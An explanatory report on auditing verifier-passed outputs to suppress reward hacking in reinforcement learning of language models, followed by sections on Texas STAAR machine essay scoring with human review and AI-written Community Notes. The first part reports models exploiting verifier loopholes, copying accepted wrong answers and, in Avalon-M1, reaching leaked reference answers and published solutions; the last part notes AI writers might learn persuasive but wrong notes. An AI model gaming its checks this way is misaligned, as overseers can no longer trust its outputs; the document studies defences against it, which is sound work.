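An audit shows whether an accepted output is correct, which rules out some possibilities the record leaves open. Moya and colleagues use audits to estimate h, the direction in which a change to the model's parameters would increase hacks fastest. Moving the parameters in the opposite direction makes hacks rarer, but it can also make correct outputs rarer because they depend on the same parameters.

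To avoid this, the researchers use only part of h. Let g be the direction in which the share of accepted outputs rises fastest, which is the direction ordinary training follows. Their projected audit correction subtracts the part of h that is at right angles to g, written h⊥:

update = g − λh⊥

Here λ sets the strength of the correction. A small step at right angles to g leaves the share of accepted outputs almost unchanged, so if it makes hacks rarer, correct outputs must become more common by the same amount.

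Ordinary training may be making hacks more common at the same time, and the correction has to outweigh that. This gives the condition for success:

λ‖h⊥‖² > h · g

The left side is the rate at which the correction reduces hacks, and the right side is the rate at which ordinary training increases them. When the inequality holds, hacks become rarer and correct outputs more common. If h points in the same direction as g, then h⊥ is zero and no value of λ satisfies the inequality.

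The condition applies to one moment in training, so the developer has to keep auditing as the policy changes. The theorem also assumes that audits cover every hack the policy produces. When audits cover only a random sample of the accepted outputs, inverse-probability weighting makes the estimate of h correct on average, but the estimate from a single batch can still point the wrong way.

#### Twelve digits, two of them checked

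The researchers tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. The model had to convert six digits into twelve according to a table, and the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt also contained a wrong answer that the verifier would accept, so the model could earn the full reward by copying it.

Each run had 20 rounds of 16 outputs. Without audits, acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The table gives averages over five runs, measured on new prompts.

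| Method | Share of accepted outputs audited | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | none | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Ordinary training | none | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction | 100% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction | 50% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Projected correction | 25% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Unprojected correction | 100% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Unprojected correction | 50% | 97.2% | 1.9% |
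| Unprojected correction | 25% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted outputs took only 72 audits per run and was nearly as good as auditing all of them. The projection did not improve the final result, but it helped the policy learn faster. With full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts after five rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

The task probably made partial auditing look easier than it usually is. There was one obvious way to earn the reward without doing the work, so one caught hack was informative about most of the others. The researchers also scaled each correction to be at least as large as the ordinary training step, however few hacks the audits had caught, so auditing less made the correction's direction less reliable but did not shrink it.

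### What reward a caught hack should receive

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, also audit outputs that have passed a check that uses few resources, but they use the audit result directly in the reward. A developer using this approach has to choose which outputs to audit and what reward to give a hack that an audit catches.

Both choices depend on how the training algorithm turns rewards into updates. Li and colleagues use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of outputs for each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward to get that output's advantage. GRPO usually also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so that groups with widely spread rewards don't dominate the updates.

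One set of experiments used programming problems from LeetCode, a website for coding practice. A program that passes the cheap check earns 3.5, and one that compiles but fails the check earns 0.5. Suppose that four of the 16 programs in a group are hacks that pass and the other 12 fail. These are the advantages before the division:

| Reward for each hack | Group average | Advantage of each hack | Advantage of each failure |
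|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no audit) | 1.25 | +2.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 (same as a failure) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (reflected penalty) | −0.25 | −2.25 | +0.75 |

If a caught hack gets the same reward as any other failure, all 16 programs have the same reward, so the group has no effect on the policy. Meanwhile, hacks in unaudited groups still become more likely.

Li and colleagues instead use a reflected penalty. If a is the reward for passing and b the reward for failing, a caught hack receives:

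2b − a = 2 × 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.5

This reward is as far below the reward for failing as the reward for passing is above it. In a group like the one in the table, it exactly reverses the advantages, so the group pushes the policy away from the hacks as strongly as it would otherwise have pushed towards them.

### Which outputs to audit

The fewer outputs in a group pass, the more training reinforces each one that does. In a group of 16, a single passing program has an advantage of 3.75 after division by the standard deviation. Each passing program has an advantage of 1.68 if four pass, 0.97 if eight pass and 0.25 if 15 pass. Catching a hack that is the only pass in its group therefore changes the update about four times as much per audit as catching the hacks in a group with eight passes.

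The researchers sort the groups in each batch by number of passes and audit whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest, until they have checked a set fraction of the batch's passes. They prove that this order leaves the least total advantage on hacks among rules that pick whole groups by pass count and give every caught hack the same reward. The proof assumes that an audit is worth no more in a group with more passes, which was nearly always close enough to true in their data.

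#### The LeetCode results

Li and colleagues started with a version of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, that had already learned to exploit a loophole in the initial check. About 24% of its programs did so. They trained it for another 40 steps of 256 programs each and allowed audits of a third of the programs that passed the check. Each audit ran the program on the problem's real test suite.

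They repeated the experiment with three random seeds, which determine the order of the prompts and other chance events. The table shows the share of programs from the last ten steps that were hacks.

| Which passing programs the audit covered | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average number of audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with the fewest passes | 0.08% | 0.00% | 0.16% | 1,353 |
| Random groups | 36.33% | 51.68% | 45.00% | 2,575 |
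| Random single programs | 45.62% | 49.92% | 55.78% | about 2,650 |

Without audits, the share was 53.4% in a single run. All three audit rules used the same penalty and the same budget, set as a fraction of the passes, so the difference in results came from which programs they audited. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes removed almost all hacking within about ten steps. It also used about half as many audits as the random rules, because there were fewer passes once the hacks were gone.

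Early in training, 55–63% of the audits in low-pass groups found a hack, compared with 44–46% in random groups. This may be because few honest programs pass when the problem is hard, so a larger share of the programs that pass are hacks.

Auditing low-pass groups rather than random ones removed the hacks, but the share of correct programs was about the same. With random groups, 84–95% of all programs, including nearly all of the correct ones, contained an attempt to exploit the loophole. With low-pass groups, at most 0.4% did. The hack rate understated how common these attempts were because it counted them only in incorrect programs.

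The reward for a caught hack mattered as much as the choice of groups. When the researchers audited every passing program but gave caught hacks the same 0.5 as a failure, hacks still made up 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4% of programs in three runs. With the reflected penalty, full auditing eliminated them. The exact size of the penalty may matter less, since −0.25 also worked in a single run with low-pass audits. Both penalties leave a caught hack with less than the 0.5 that an honest failure earns.

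#### When the audits are too few

Auditing low-pass groups failed when the budget was 10% of the passes instead of a third. Hacks made up 40.2% and 45.0% of programs at the end of two runs, compared with 0.12% and 0.27% when the budget was 20%. At 10%, the corrections in the audited groups could not outweigh the reinforcement of hacks everywhere else. Moya and colleagues' condition has the same form, with corrections weighed against reinforcement.

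A heavier penalty did not make up for the missing audits. When a caught hack received a reward of −11.5, hacks fell to about 2% of programs halfway through the run, but then rose to 10%, and to 45% when the researchers continued training. Dividing by the standard deviation limits the effect of a heavier penalty. In a group of 16, no advantage can fall below −3.75, however low the reward.

Multiplying the change in the audited groups' advantages by 3.1 after that division did work. In one run at the 10% budget, hacks fell to 0.04% of programs with a third of the audits the original method used.

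Li and colleagues could often forecast whether an audit rule would succeed. They took the outputs for about 1,000 prompts at the start of a run and calculated the total advantage that the rule would leave on hacks. If the total was negative, they predicted that hacking would die out. The forecast was right for 33 of 39 runs, and for 13 of the 16 they had predicted in advance. However, the calculation requires knowing which of those outputs are hacks. One sample of 1,000 groups contained 5,250 passes to check, while a training run with low-pass audits needed about 1,400 audits, so if people did the checking, the forecast would require more human ratings than the audits.

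A low-pass rule also leaves many groups unchecked. When caught hacks received the same reward as failures, hacking spread until over 80% of hacks were in groups where at least 12 of the 16 programs passed. Auditing low-pass groups then found no more hacks than auditing random ones. With the reflected penalty, hacking collapsed before it spread this way, but the outcome might be worse in a run that starts after hacking has spread. The share of audits that catch a hack also can't be used to estimate how common hacks are, because the audited groups are not a random sample.

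### The cost of unbiased weighting

Li and colleagues tested random audits with inverse-probability weighting on Countdown-Code, where a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. A pass earns 1.2 and a failure 0.2, so the reflected penalty is −0.8. With 28% of passes audited, the weighted reward for a caught hack is:

1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2) / 0.28 = −5.94

This gives audited and unaudited hacks together an average reward of −0.8, the same as a full audit. Hacks fell below 1% of outputs in all three runs, but the policies' solve rates on new problems were 6.1, 11.8 and 7.3 percentage points lower than those of policies trained with low-pass audits. Another version, which weights the advantages of whole groups instead of single rewards, did 8.0, 11.5 and 10.0 points worse.

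Both versions aim at the update a full audit would produce, and full audits ended within about two points of the low-pass method on new problems. Their loss of accuracy must therefore come from the randomness of the weighted corrections or from how both versions spread the audits. Each update applies large corrections to a few hacks and none to the rest. In one run, the researchers kept the weighting but gave groups with fewer passes a higher chance of an audit, which recovered most of the loss. They set those chances using the 5,250 checked passes, which they did not count in the run's budget.

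Weighting single rewards also works badly with GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. Suppose a group has four hacks and four honest failures, and an audit catches one hack. Its reward of −5.94 lowers the average so far that the three uncaught hacks each get a positive advantage of 0.59, while the failures each get only 0.17. In a run that combined this weighting with the division, hacks still made up 19% of outputs at the end.

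Weighting did better on LeetCode. The group version suppressed hacking in two of three runs, left it at 3.4% in the third and caused no detectable loss of accuracy. It also worked in a single run at the 10% budget, where unweighted low-pass audits had failed. An unbiased correction is useful for getting an average right, as described in the previous section, but in training a slightly biased correction with less noise can produce a better policy, at least when the budget is large enough.

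Li and colleagues also tried the projected correction from Moya and colleagues on Countdown-Code. The original rule ruined the policy within one step. An adapted version ended with hacks in 64.8% of outputs, and leaving out the projection reduced this to 15.2%. Each figure comes from a single run with an altered method, so they are weak evidence against the theory. But the easy success with 72 audits on the digit task doesn't automatically carry over to other tasks.

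The low-pass method has also had limited testing. The experiments used two kinds of task, models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, and 40 training steps that began after hacking had emerged. The researchers don't know whether hacking would return in longer runs. Their main measures didn't capture a tendency for some policies to write longer answers. Above all, they assume the audit is reliable, and warn that a strong check with blind spots would push the policy towards those blind spots.

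### If the auditors are people

Moya and colleagues leave imperfect audits to future work, but a simple calculation gives an idea of their effect. Suppose human auditors misjudge a fraction e of the correct outputs and the same fraction e of the hacks. With the LeetCode rewards and the reflected penalty, the average rewards for audited outputs are:

correct output: (1 − e) × 3.5 + e × (−2.5) = 3.5 − 6e

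hack: (1 − e) × (−2.5) + e × 3.5 = −2.5 + 6e

The gap between them is 6 − 12e, or 6(1 − 2e). Mistakes therefore shrink the gap by the factor 1 − 2e:

| Auditors' error rate (e) | Average reward, correct output | Average reward, hack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5 | −2.5 | 6.0 |
| 10% | 2.9 | −1.9 | 4.8 |
| 25% | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

An error rate of 25% may be plausible for subjective judgements. Xu and colleagues reversed that share of the human labels in HH-RLHF, although some of the labels they changed may have been right.

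The same factor applies to the projected correction. When auditors make these mistakes, their estimate of the direction that increases hacks averages (1 − 2e)h + eg. The projection removes the part along g, leaving (1 − 2e)h⊥. This correction still points in the right direction but is shorter, so with an error rate of 10% the developer would need to make λ 25% larger to get the same average effect.

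Human error is another reason to use the reflected penalty. If caught hacks received 0.5, like other failures, and auditors missed one hack in ten, an audited hack would earn 0.8 on average. Training would still favor hacks over honest failures, which earn less. With the reflected penalty, an audited hack earns less on average than an honest failure as long as auditors are right more than half the time.

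#### Wrongly penalised outputs

These averages don't show that, as audits make hacks rarer, a larger share of the penalties falls on correct outputs. Suppose hacks make up 1% of audited outputs and auditors are wrong 10% of the time. In 1,000 audits, they catch nine of the ten hacks and wrongly penalise 99 of the 990 correct outputs, so about 92% of the penalties fall on correct work.

Low-pass audits make each of these mistakes more harmful. If one program out of 16 solves a hard problem, its advantage should be 3.75, so that training strongly reinforces it. If an auditor mistakes it for a hack, its advantage becomes −3.75, and training discourages the only correct solution in the group.

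A second person could check only the outputs that the first person wants to penalise. In the example, this takes 108 extra ratings. If the second person also has an error rate of 10% and makes mistakes independently, wrongful penalties fall from 99 to about ten, but about one more hack goes unpenalised.

The assumption of independent errors fails if an output is convincing enough to fool most people. Auditors might be right 90% of the time overall and still pass nearly every instance of one kind of hack. That hack then earns the full 3.5 almost every time, so training reinforces it as strongly as it reinforces correct answers. Neither a larger penalty nor a second rater who misses the same hack would change this.

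#### The time it takes

Low-pass auditing on LeetCode used about 34 audits per step, and each step took around three minutes. If each audit took one minute, about 11 people would have to work at once to keep up. Judging whether a program is correct probably takes longer. At ten minutes per audit, the two-hour run would need 225 hours of human work, or more than five weeks for one person. Training could pause for the ratings, but the computers would then be idle most of the time.

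The method would also need some changes to work with an AI judge that gives scores instead of passes and failures. A developer could choose a pass mark and count passes as before, or audit the outputs whose scores are furthest above their group's average. Neither paper tested these options.

### Periodic audits in a larger run

Auditors who aim to repair the grading rather than correct individual rewards don't have to reach a verdict before the next update. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes audits of this kind during the training of Avalon-M1-Mini. The model has 120 billion parameters, and up to nine copies of it work together on a task. It trained on 147 environments, each a collection of tasks with its own grading method. Some environments used an AI judge with a rubric.

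Every one to three days, the team examined logs from 10,000 to 100,000 training sessions. They first searched for known warning signs, such as many sessions ending on exactly the same score. They then reconstructed what the agents had submitted in the three highest-scoring sessions from each environment, which came to at most 441 sessions per round, or about 0.4% to 4% of the total. They confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it.

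The description of these checks identifies the auditors only as "we", so it's unclear how much of the reading people did and how much they gave to AI models. Avalon-M1 is therefore an example of periodic auditing, but it isn't evidence of how well human auditors do the job.

The reason for checking the top scores is much the same as for auditing low-pass groups. Sessions that score well above others on the same task get the largest advantages, so an undetected hack in one of them influences the policy most.

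The audits found faults that a review of the environments before training had missed. In 60 environments, agents could see part of the reference answer. In 16, a trivial submission, such as one that gave the same response to everything, could earn much of the score. The team made 305 fixes for these and other faults during the run.

With periodic repairs, the policy can keep learning from a fault until the next round, and a repair doesn't undo what the policy has already learned.

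One repair was often not enough. The team closed one route to the published solutions in a set of coding tasks, but a later audit found that agents had used another in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. A single audit at the start of training would have missed the second route.

Zarov and colleagues also report false alarms from their new safeguards, and advise measuring how often these occur in real sessions. They warn about technical faults that give an agent a score of zero, because the policy learns from that zero as though the work had been bad. If such faults are more common with certain ways of working, training will discourage them even when they produce correct results.

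## Machine scoring of school essays in Texas with human review of a share

Programs did the auditing in both audit experiments of 2026, but in Texas people check machine scores by the million. Since December 2023 a computer program has scored most of the written answers on the state's school tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), and people have scored about a quarter. The program grades pupils and doesn't train a model, so no policy is learning to exploit its mistakes. But Texas still has to decide which machine scores people should check, and the schools it grades can object to the result.

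### How the engine learns from people

The program, which the state calls an automated scoring engine, is much narrower than a chatbot because it only predicts the score a person would give. The Texas Education Agency describes how it prepares the engine in *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). Pupils first answer each new question in a field test that doesn't count towards their results. Educators choose example answers for each score, human scorers train on those examples, and the engine learns from field-test answers that people have scored. Before using the engine, the agency checks it on answers it has not processed. The engine must match human scorers as often as they match each other, and its scores must have a similar spread.

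The reading tests include short-answer questions, worth one or two points each, and an essay. A reader gives the essay up to three points for ideas and up to two for conventions such as grammar. The final score is the sum of two readers' marks, so the maximum is ten. The engine reproduces this process with two models, one for each reader.

Cambium Assessment, which supplies the scoring engine, retrained it a few days after the spring 2024 tests closed, using human scores from a random sample of that spring's answers. The new version then rescored all the answers. Fresh human scores like these fix a correction that has become outdated.

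### Which answers people score

The engine scores every answer first. In spring 2024 it scored 9.7 million answers on the reading tests, and people then scored 28.2% of them, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on Cambium's work.

| Why a person scored the answer | Answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random check | 926,506 | 9.6% |
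| Low confidence | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |
| Unusual answer or score | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| Total | 2,737,524 | 28.2% |

The human scorers didn't see the engine's score, and theirs became the final one.

Under the low-confidence rule, a separate model estimates how likely the engine's score is to match a person's, and the tenth of answers with the lowest estimates go to people. Cambium applied the rule both before and after retraining, so more than a tenth of answers were selected. The rule fixes roughly how many answers people review, while the threshold method of Jung and colleagues limits the error rate among the verdicts that get no human review.

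The low-confidence rule found answers that the engine was worse at scoring. On short answers, the engine matched the human score 87% of the time in the random sample and 73% of the time when its confidence was low. These low-confidence answers were harder for people too, but two people still agreed on 79% of them.

The rule for unusual answers made poorer use of human time. It sent about 65,000 answers to expert scorers because so many of the words in them were missing from the engine's training data. On every question, the experts gave zero to at least 97% of these answers. Cambium suggests such answers may not need a human check.

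Other essays get a zero without anyone looking at them. The reasons include having eight words or fewer, matching the passage or the instructions in at least 80% of the text, and being mostly in Spanish. These rules applied to about 10% of all essays, or some 320,000, and to nearly 16% of third-grade essays. The random sample also excludes these essays, so their audit probability is zero. A person would probably give most of them zero too, but no routine check measures how often.

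### What the machine saves

The agency's director of student assessment told The Texas Tribune (2024) that it hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024. The Austin Chronicle cites an agency representative for a cut of almost 10,000 from about 15,000, with net savings of about $9.8 million. The two accounts may count scorers differently, but both imply a cut of about two-thirds.

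The agency also estimates that hand scoring would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, as Menchaca (2026) reports in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*. That is $2 to $3 for each of the seven million reading answers that only the engine scored in spring 2024, or less if the estimate also covers science and social studies.

ETS, which runs the GRE admissions test, has long used an older and more expensive arrangement in which a person and a program called e-rater both score each essay, and a second person scores it if their scores differ by too much. Every essay therefore has a human reader who might notice a confident mistake by the program. In Texas in spring 2024, such a mistake on an ordinary-looking essay could be found only if the essay was in the random sample or someone asked for a rescore.

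The difference in human work is smaller than it seems. ETS's method would have needed at least 2.9 million human readings for the Texas essays of spring 2024, excluding essays automatically given a zero. Texas needed about 1.9 million, because the 942,102 essays that went to people normally had two readers each. An expert also read an essay if the two readers' scores differed by more than a point.

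### The dispute over zeros

Districts and teachers became suspicious of the engine after its first round of tests, in December 2023. According to the teachers' union Texas AFT, about 80% of the written answers on the English II test scored zero, compared with about a quarter the previous spring, when people scored them all. The agency replied that many pupils who take the winter test are retaking it after failing.

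The engine and human scorers can be compared more fairly when both score the same answers. Comparing the two tests can't isolate the effect of the engine, because the pupils changed as well as the scorer. *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* (2024), from Education Service Center Region 13, reports that when the engine rescored answers from spring 2023 that people had already scored, it matched a human score at least as often as two people matched each other. The centre supports schools in central Texas, and its document defends the engine.

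In the random sample from spring 2024, people gave an average of 4.22 points out of ten across the eight essay questions, and the engine gave 4.26. The largest gap on any question was about 0.2 points, with the engine scoring higher. Cambium also compared the scores by sex, ethnicity, family income and whether pupils were still learning English. The scores met Cambium's limits for every group on every question, except on one question for boys and one for English learners.

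These figures may make the engine look slightly better than it is, because about a sixth of the essays in the sample were also used to retrain it. They exclude the automatic zeros. Still, they are good evidence that in spring 2024 the engine was not generally harsher than people on the essays it actually scored.

A group of districts sued the state in 2024, partly over machine scoring, and lost in July 2025. Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on its tests and gave expert evidence for the state, attributed the low scores to a real decline in achievement.

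### Paying for a second reading

A district can ask for a human to rescore a test. Under the rules in the Texas Assessment Program's *Reporting Events*, the district pays $50 if the score doesn't improve and nothing if it does. Rescoring can't lower the score. This is a form of appeal, which differs from an audit because the people affected choose the cases.

Menchaca reports that requests to rescore reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. In 2026, human reviewers raised more than 13,300 scores, about 21% of those submitted. By the end of July 2025, with reviews still under way, about 28% of the scores submitted that year had changed, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025).

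Dallas has been one of the most active districts in requesting rescoring. In 2025 it submitted 5,420 tests, and 35% of the scores rose, compared with about 43% the year before. "I consider two times a pattern," said its superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde. At one Dallas high school, seven pupils went from failing an English test to passing it after rescoring, which spared some of them a remedial class.

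The agency replied that districts mostly submit tests with a good chance of a higher score, and that judging writing always involves some variation. It also said that people had given some of the disputed scores. In the 2026 figures, people had originally scored 42% of the tests whose scores rose.

That is a larger share than the quarter or so of answers that people score, but it doesn't show that people are less accurate than the engine. People score the borderline answers, which are the most likely to receive a different score on a second reading. Districts may also have submitted human-scored and machine-scored tests at different rates.

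### Why the rescoring rate is not an error rate

About 3.2 million pupils took the reading tests in spring 2026, and districts submitted about 2% of the tests. If u is the share of the other 98% that would also rise on a second reading, then:

share of all tests that would rise = 0.02 × 0.21 + 0.98 × u

The answer is 1.4% if u is 1%, and 20% if u is 20%. The rescoring results would be the same in both cases, because nobody reread the other tests.

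Both sides have nevertheless used these results to describe the whole system. The agency points out that scores changed on fewer than 0.5% of all written answers on the reading tests, but this is the error rate only if every uncontested score was right. The districts cite rates of a third or more among the tests they chose, which would apply to all tests only if they had chosen at random.

The rate depends heavily on which tests a district picks. In 2026 it was 34% in Dallas and 24% in Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City, a district near San Antonio, according to KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026). Within Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City, it was 29% for grades 3 to 8 and 8% for high-school English.

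If people reread 1,000 randomly chosen tests, they could estimate u to within about three percentage points. They would need to record the scores that fell as well as those that rose, or ordinary variation between readers would look like harsh marking.

The random sample from 2024 suggests how large that variation is. On the ideas part of the essay, the engine's score matched the combined score of the two human readers on about 54% of essays. The average scores were almost the same, so the human score was probably higher on about 23% of essays and lower on a similar share. A rate of 21% could therefore occur without any selection by districts or bias in the engine, although the 2024 figure comes from different questions and covers only part of the score.

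The third-grade results of 2025 are harder to explain this way. If a second reading is as likely to lower a score as to raise it, at most about half of a random set of scores should rise. Scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted across the state, and on 85% of the roughly 450 from Dallas. Nearly 40% of the Dallas tests gained at least four points out of ten. Districts may have been good at spotting third-grade essays that were scored too low, or the original scoring may have been faulty. The agency could find out by comparing engine and human scores on a random sample of third-grade essays from that spring.

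Even a random sample shows only how far the engine and people differ. The judge in the districts' lawsuit likewise wrote that a changed score after rescoring shows a disagreement but doesn't establish which score was right.

### Who benefits from an appeal

Because scores can only rise, a second reading tends to add points even when neither reading is biased. Suppose the second score is one point higher for a quarter of essays and one point lower for another quarter. Keeping only the increases adds a quarter of a point per essay on average. This gives pupils whose district submits their tests an advantage over equally good pupils elsewhere.

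Districts would pay about $2.6 million for the 2026 round at $50 for each unsuccessful request, or roughly $190 for each score raised. The principal of the Dallas high school thought few parents there, most of whom have low incomes, would risk $50 of their own money.

The scores also affect schools, because the state rates them from A to F largely on these tests and can take over districts with repeated failures. Dallas estimated that rescoring in 2026, including some that the state did automatically, raised the ratings of five schools, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026).

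### Rescoring without a request

Since December 2025, human readers have automatically rescored the essay of any pupil who is one point short of the next performance level. A state law, House Bill 8, requires this from the 2027–28 school year, but the Texas Education Agency started early, as it announced in *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. The rule applies regardless of the engine's confidence in the score, and it also covers pupils whose districts would not have paid for rescoring.

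The free rescoring is still one-sided, since nobody rereads the essays of pupils who only just reached a level. In Northside, a large San Antonio district, it affected 23% of the reading tests in grades 3 to 8. Some districts said it left them money to request more rescoring themselves, and one did so for pupils who were two points short of a level.

In a separate review in 2026, experts accepted some typed words, numbers and short phrases that the original scoring rules had rejected. The agency's example was "ferst" for "first". About 27,200 pupils gained credit, roughly twice as many as gained it from district requests that year, according to Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026). The scoring engine had graded none of these answers, so the result isn't evidence about its accuracy. But once the experts had accepted an answer,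 every pupil who had given it could receive credit without a district request.

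## Community Notes: AI writes, human raters decide

In the Community Notes programme on X (formerly Twitter), an AI-written fact-check appears under a post only after human volunteers have approved it, whereas most of the machine scores in Texas stand without a human reading. Volunteers write short, sourced notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. AI models have also written notes since September 2025, but only people can rate them.

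In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) argue that AI can write the notes as long as a diverse group of people makes the decision, because people trust a note based on who evaluates it, not who drafted it. Three of the nine authors worked on Community Notes at X.

### Why the most popular note can lose

X doesn't simply count votes, because the larger political camp could then approve whatever it liked. A note has to win over people who usually disagree with each other. To estimate whether it has, X uses matrix factorisation, which explains a large table of ratings with a few numbers for each rater and each note:

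predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

1. A rating of helpful counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0.
2. μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous rater u is compared with other people.
3. f_u is the rater's viewpoint and f_n is the note's slant. Their product raises the predicted rating when the two match and lowers it when they clash. The algorithm infers both from past ratings, without asking anyone about their politics, but in practice f_u closely follows the left–right divide.
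4. i_n is the approval left over once generosity and viewpoint are accounted for. This is the note's helpfulness score, and X shows the note if the score is high enough.

Suppose 100 people rate each of two notes. To keep the arithmetic simple, μ + i_u is 0.5 for everyone, and f_u is −1 for left-leaning raters and +1 for right-leaning ones.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | 76 of 80 (95%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
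| Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | 2 of 20 (10%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Total approval | 78% | 70% |
| Slant (f_n) | −0.425 | 0 |
| Helpfulness score (i_n) | 0.025 | 0.20 |

For note A, the model must satisfy 0.5 + i_n − f_n = 0.95 for raters on the left and 0.5 + i_n + f_n = 0.10 for raters on the right. Adding the two equations gives i_n = 0.025. Note A has more approval, but its slant explains nearly all of it, so note B ranks higher.

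The real algorithm also pulls every score towards zero, more strongly when a note has few ratings (Li and Bakker, 2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*). If i_n were the only number to estimate, the score after n ratings would be the unadjusted score times n / (n + c), where c sets the strength of the pull. With c at 10, note B's unadjusted 0.20 would become 0.10 with ten ratings and 0.18 with 100. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X can show it and about five before X can classify it as not helpful. Until it reaches either verdict, its status is "needs more ratings".

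Notes need broad approval to pass, and accurate notes on partisan claims often don't get it. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, by a researcher who runs an AI writer, describes a rumour that officials had rigged the ballot count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed the rumour. People and AI models submitted notes on it, but none passed.

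### Predicted ratings as a reward

Li and colleagues also propose training AI writers on the ratings, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how various types of user would rate a draft. The developer would calculate the helpfulness score from those predicted ratings and use it as the reward. A reward model that predicted only total approval would push the writer towards notes like A.

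This makes the reward model an AI judge, which brings the usual risk of reward hacking. Li and colleagues warn that a writer might learn to produce notes that are persuasive and seem neutral but are wrong, and that stronger models could assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. Human raters are a weak defence against this, because they will approve a note that fools them, and that note then becomes a good example in the next round of training.

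AI writers that maximise the predicted score could all settle on the same bland, inoffensive prose, so Li and colleagues suggest also rewarding novelty. People might stop writing notes if AI models produce them in bulk, and the volume could overwhelm the raters. To reduce the load, Li and colleagues propose grouping near-identical notes and reusing approved notes on similar posts. They also suggest having AI models argue for and against a note so that raters can spot its flaws sooner.

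### How X rations its raters' time

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the system as it ran in June 2026. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X, so their figures are X's own.

Anyone can build an AI writer. X supplies it with posts that users have flagged, for example by requesting a note. A new writer's notes must first pass automatic checks for working links, abuse and opinionated wording. After that, the number of notes it may submit each day depends on its hit rate:

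hit rate = (notes shown − notes rated not helpful) / notes submitted

One version of this calculation leaves out notes that too few people have rated. If X shows 14 of a writer's last 100 notes and raters reject four, the hit rate is 10% and the writer may submit 50 notes a day. If X shows 24 and raters reject four, the hit rate is 20% and the limit rises to 500. This tenfold increase gives developers a strong reason to submit only notes likely to succeed.

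The most productive AI writer is X's own Community Writer. It drafts notes with two versions of Grok, SpaceXAI's language model, one of which was trained further on what people previously found helpful. Miller and colleagues call this extra training "specialised post-training", and it may or may not be the reinforcement learning that Li and colleagues proposed. X's rules forbid using its content to train a foundation model, so outside developers may be less able to train on the ratings.

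Another version of Grok predicts whether X will show a draft, and the system discards drafts that are unlikely to be shown. Once a submitted note has at least three ratings, a simpler model estimates its chances and can withdraw it, so that people don't spend more time rating a note that will probably fail.

Over four weeks in June, the Community Writer drafted notes for about 240,000 posts, counting a post again each time it came back through another queue. It submitted notes for about 40,000, and X showed about 3,600. AI filters stopped five of every six drafts before any volunteer could rate them, so the volunteers' ratings can't reveal good drafts that the filters discarded. A person can still write a note on the same post, which partly makes up for such mistakes.

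### How AI-written notes have fared

X publishes its notes and ratings, so outsiders can compare AI and human writers. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the think tank R Street Institute, counted 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026, of which X showed 5,673. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for February to May 2026 in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts.

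| Analysis | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute, all posts | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues, all posts | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker, same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |

Human notes on the posts that Li and Bakker studied succeeded about twice as often as human notes in general. AI writers work only on posts that users have flagged, where a note is more likely to succeed, so the choice of posts may explain much of the AI writers' lead in the first two rows.

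The last row is unfair to AI in a different way. The AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. AI notes ended up with a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, which lowered the AI notes' scores.

Some people rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, which gives a fairer comparison. They gave the two notes the same rating 71% of the time and preferred the AI note in 54% of the remaining cases, a small but real advantage. The advantage was largest among raters near the political centre and smaller among those on the right. Raters were more likely to say AI notes had good sources and less likely to call them biased. They were also more likely to call AI notes unnecessary, often because the AI writer had fact-checked a joke or an opinion.

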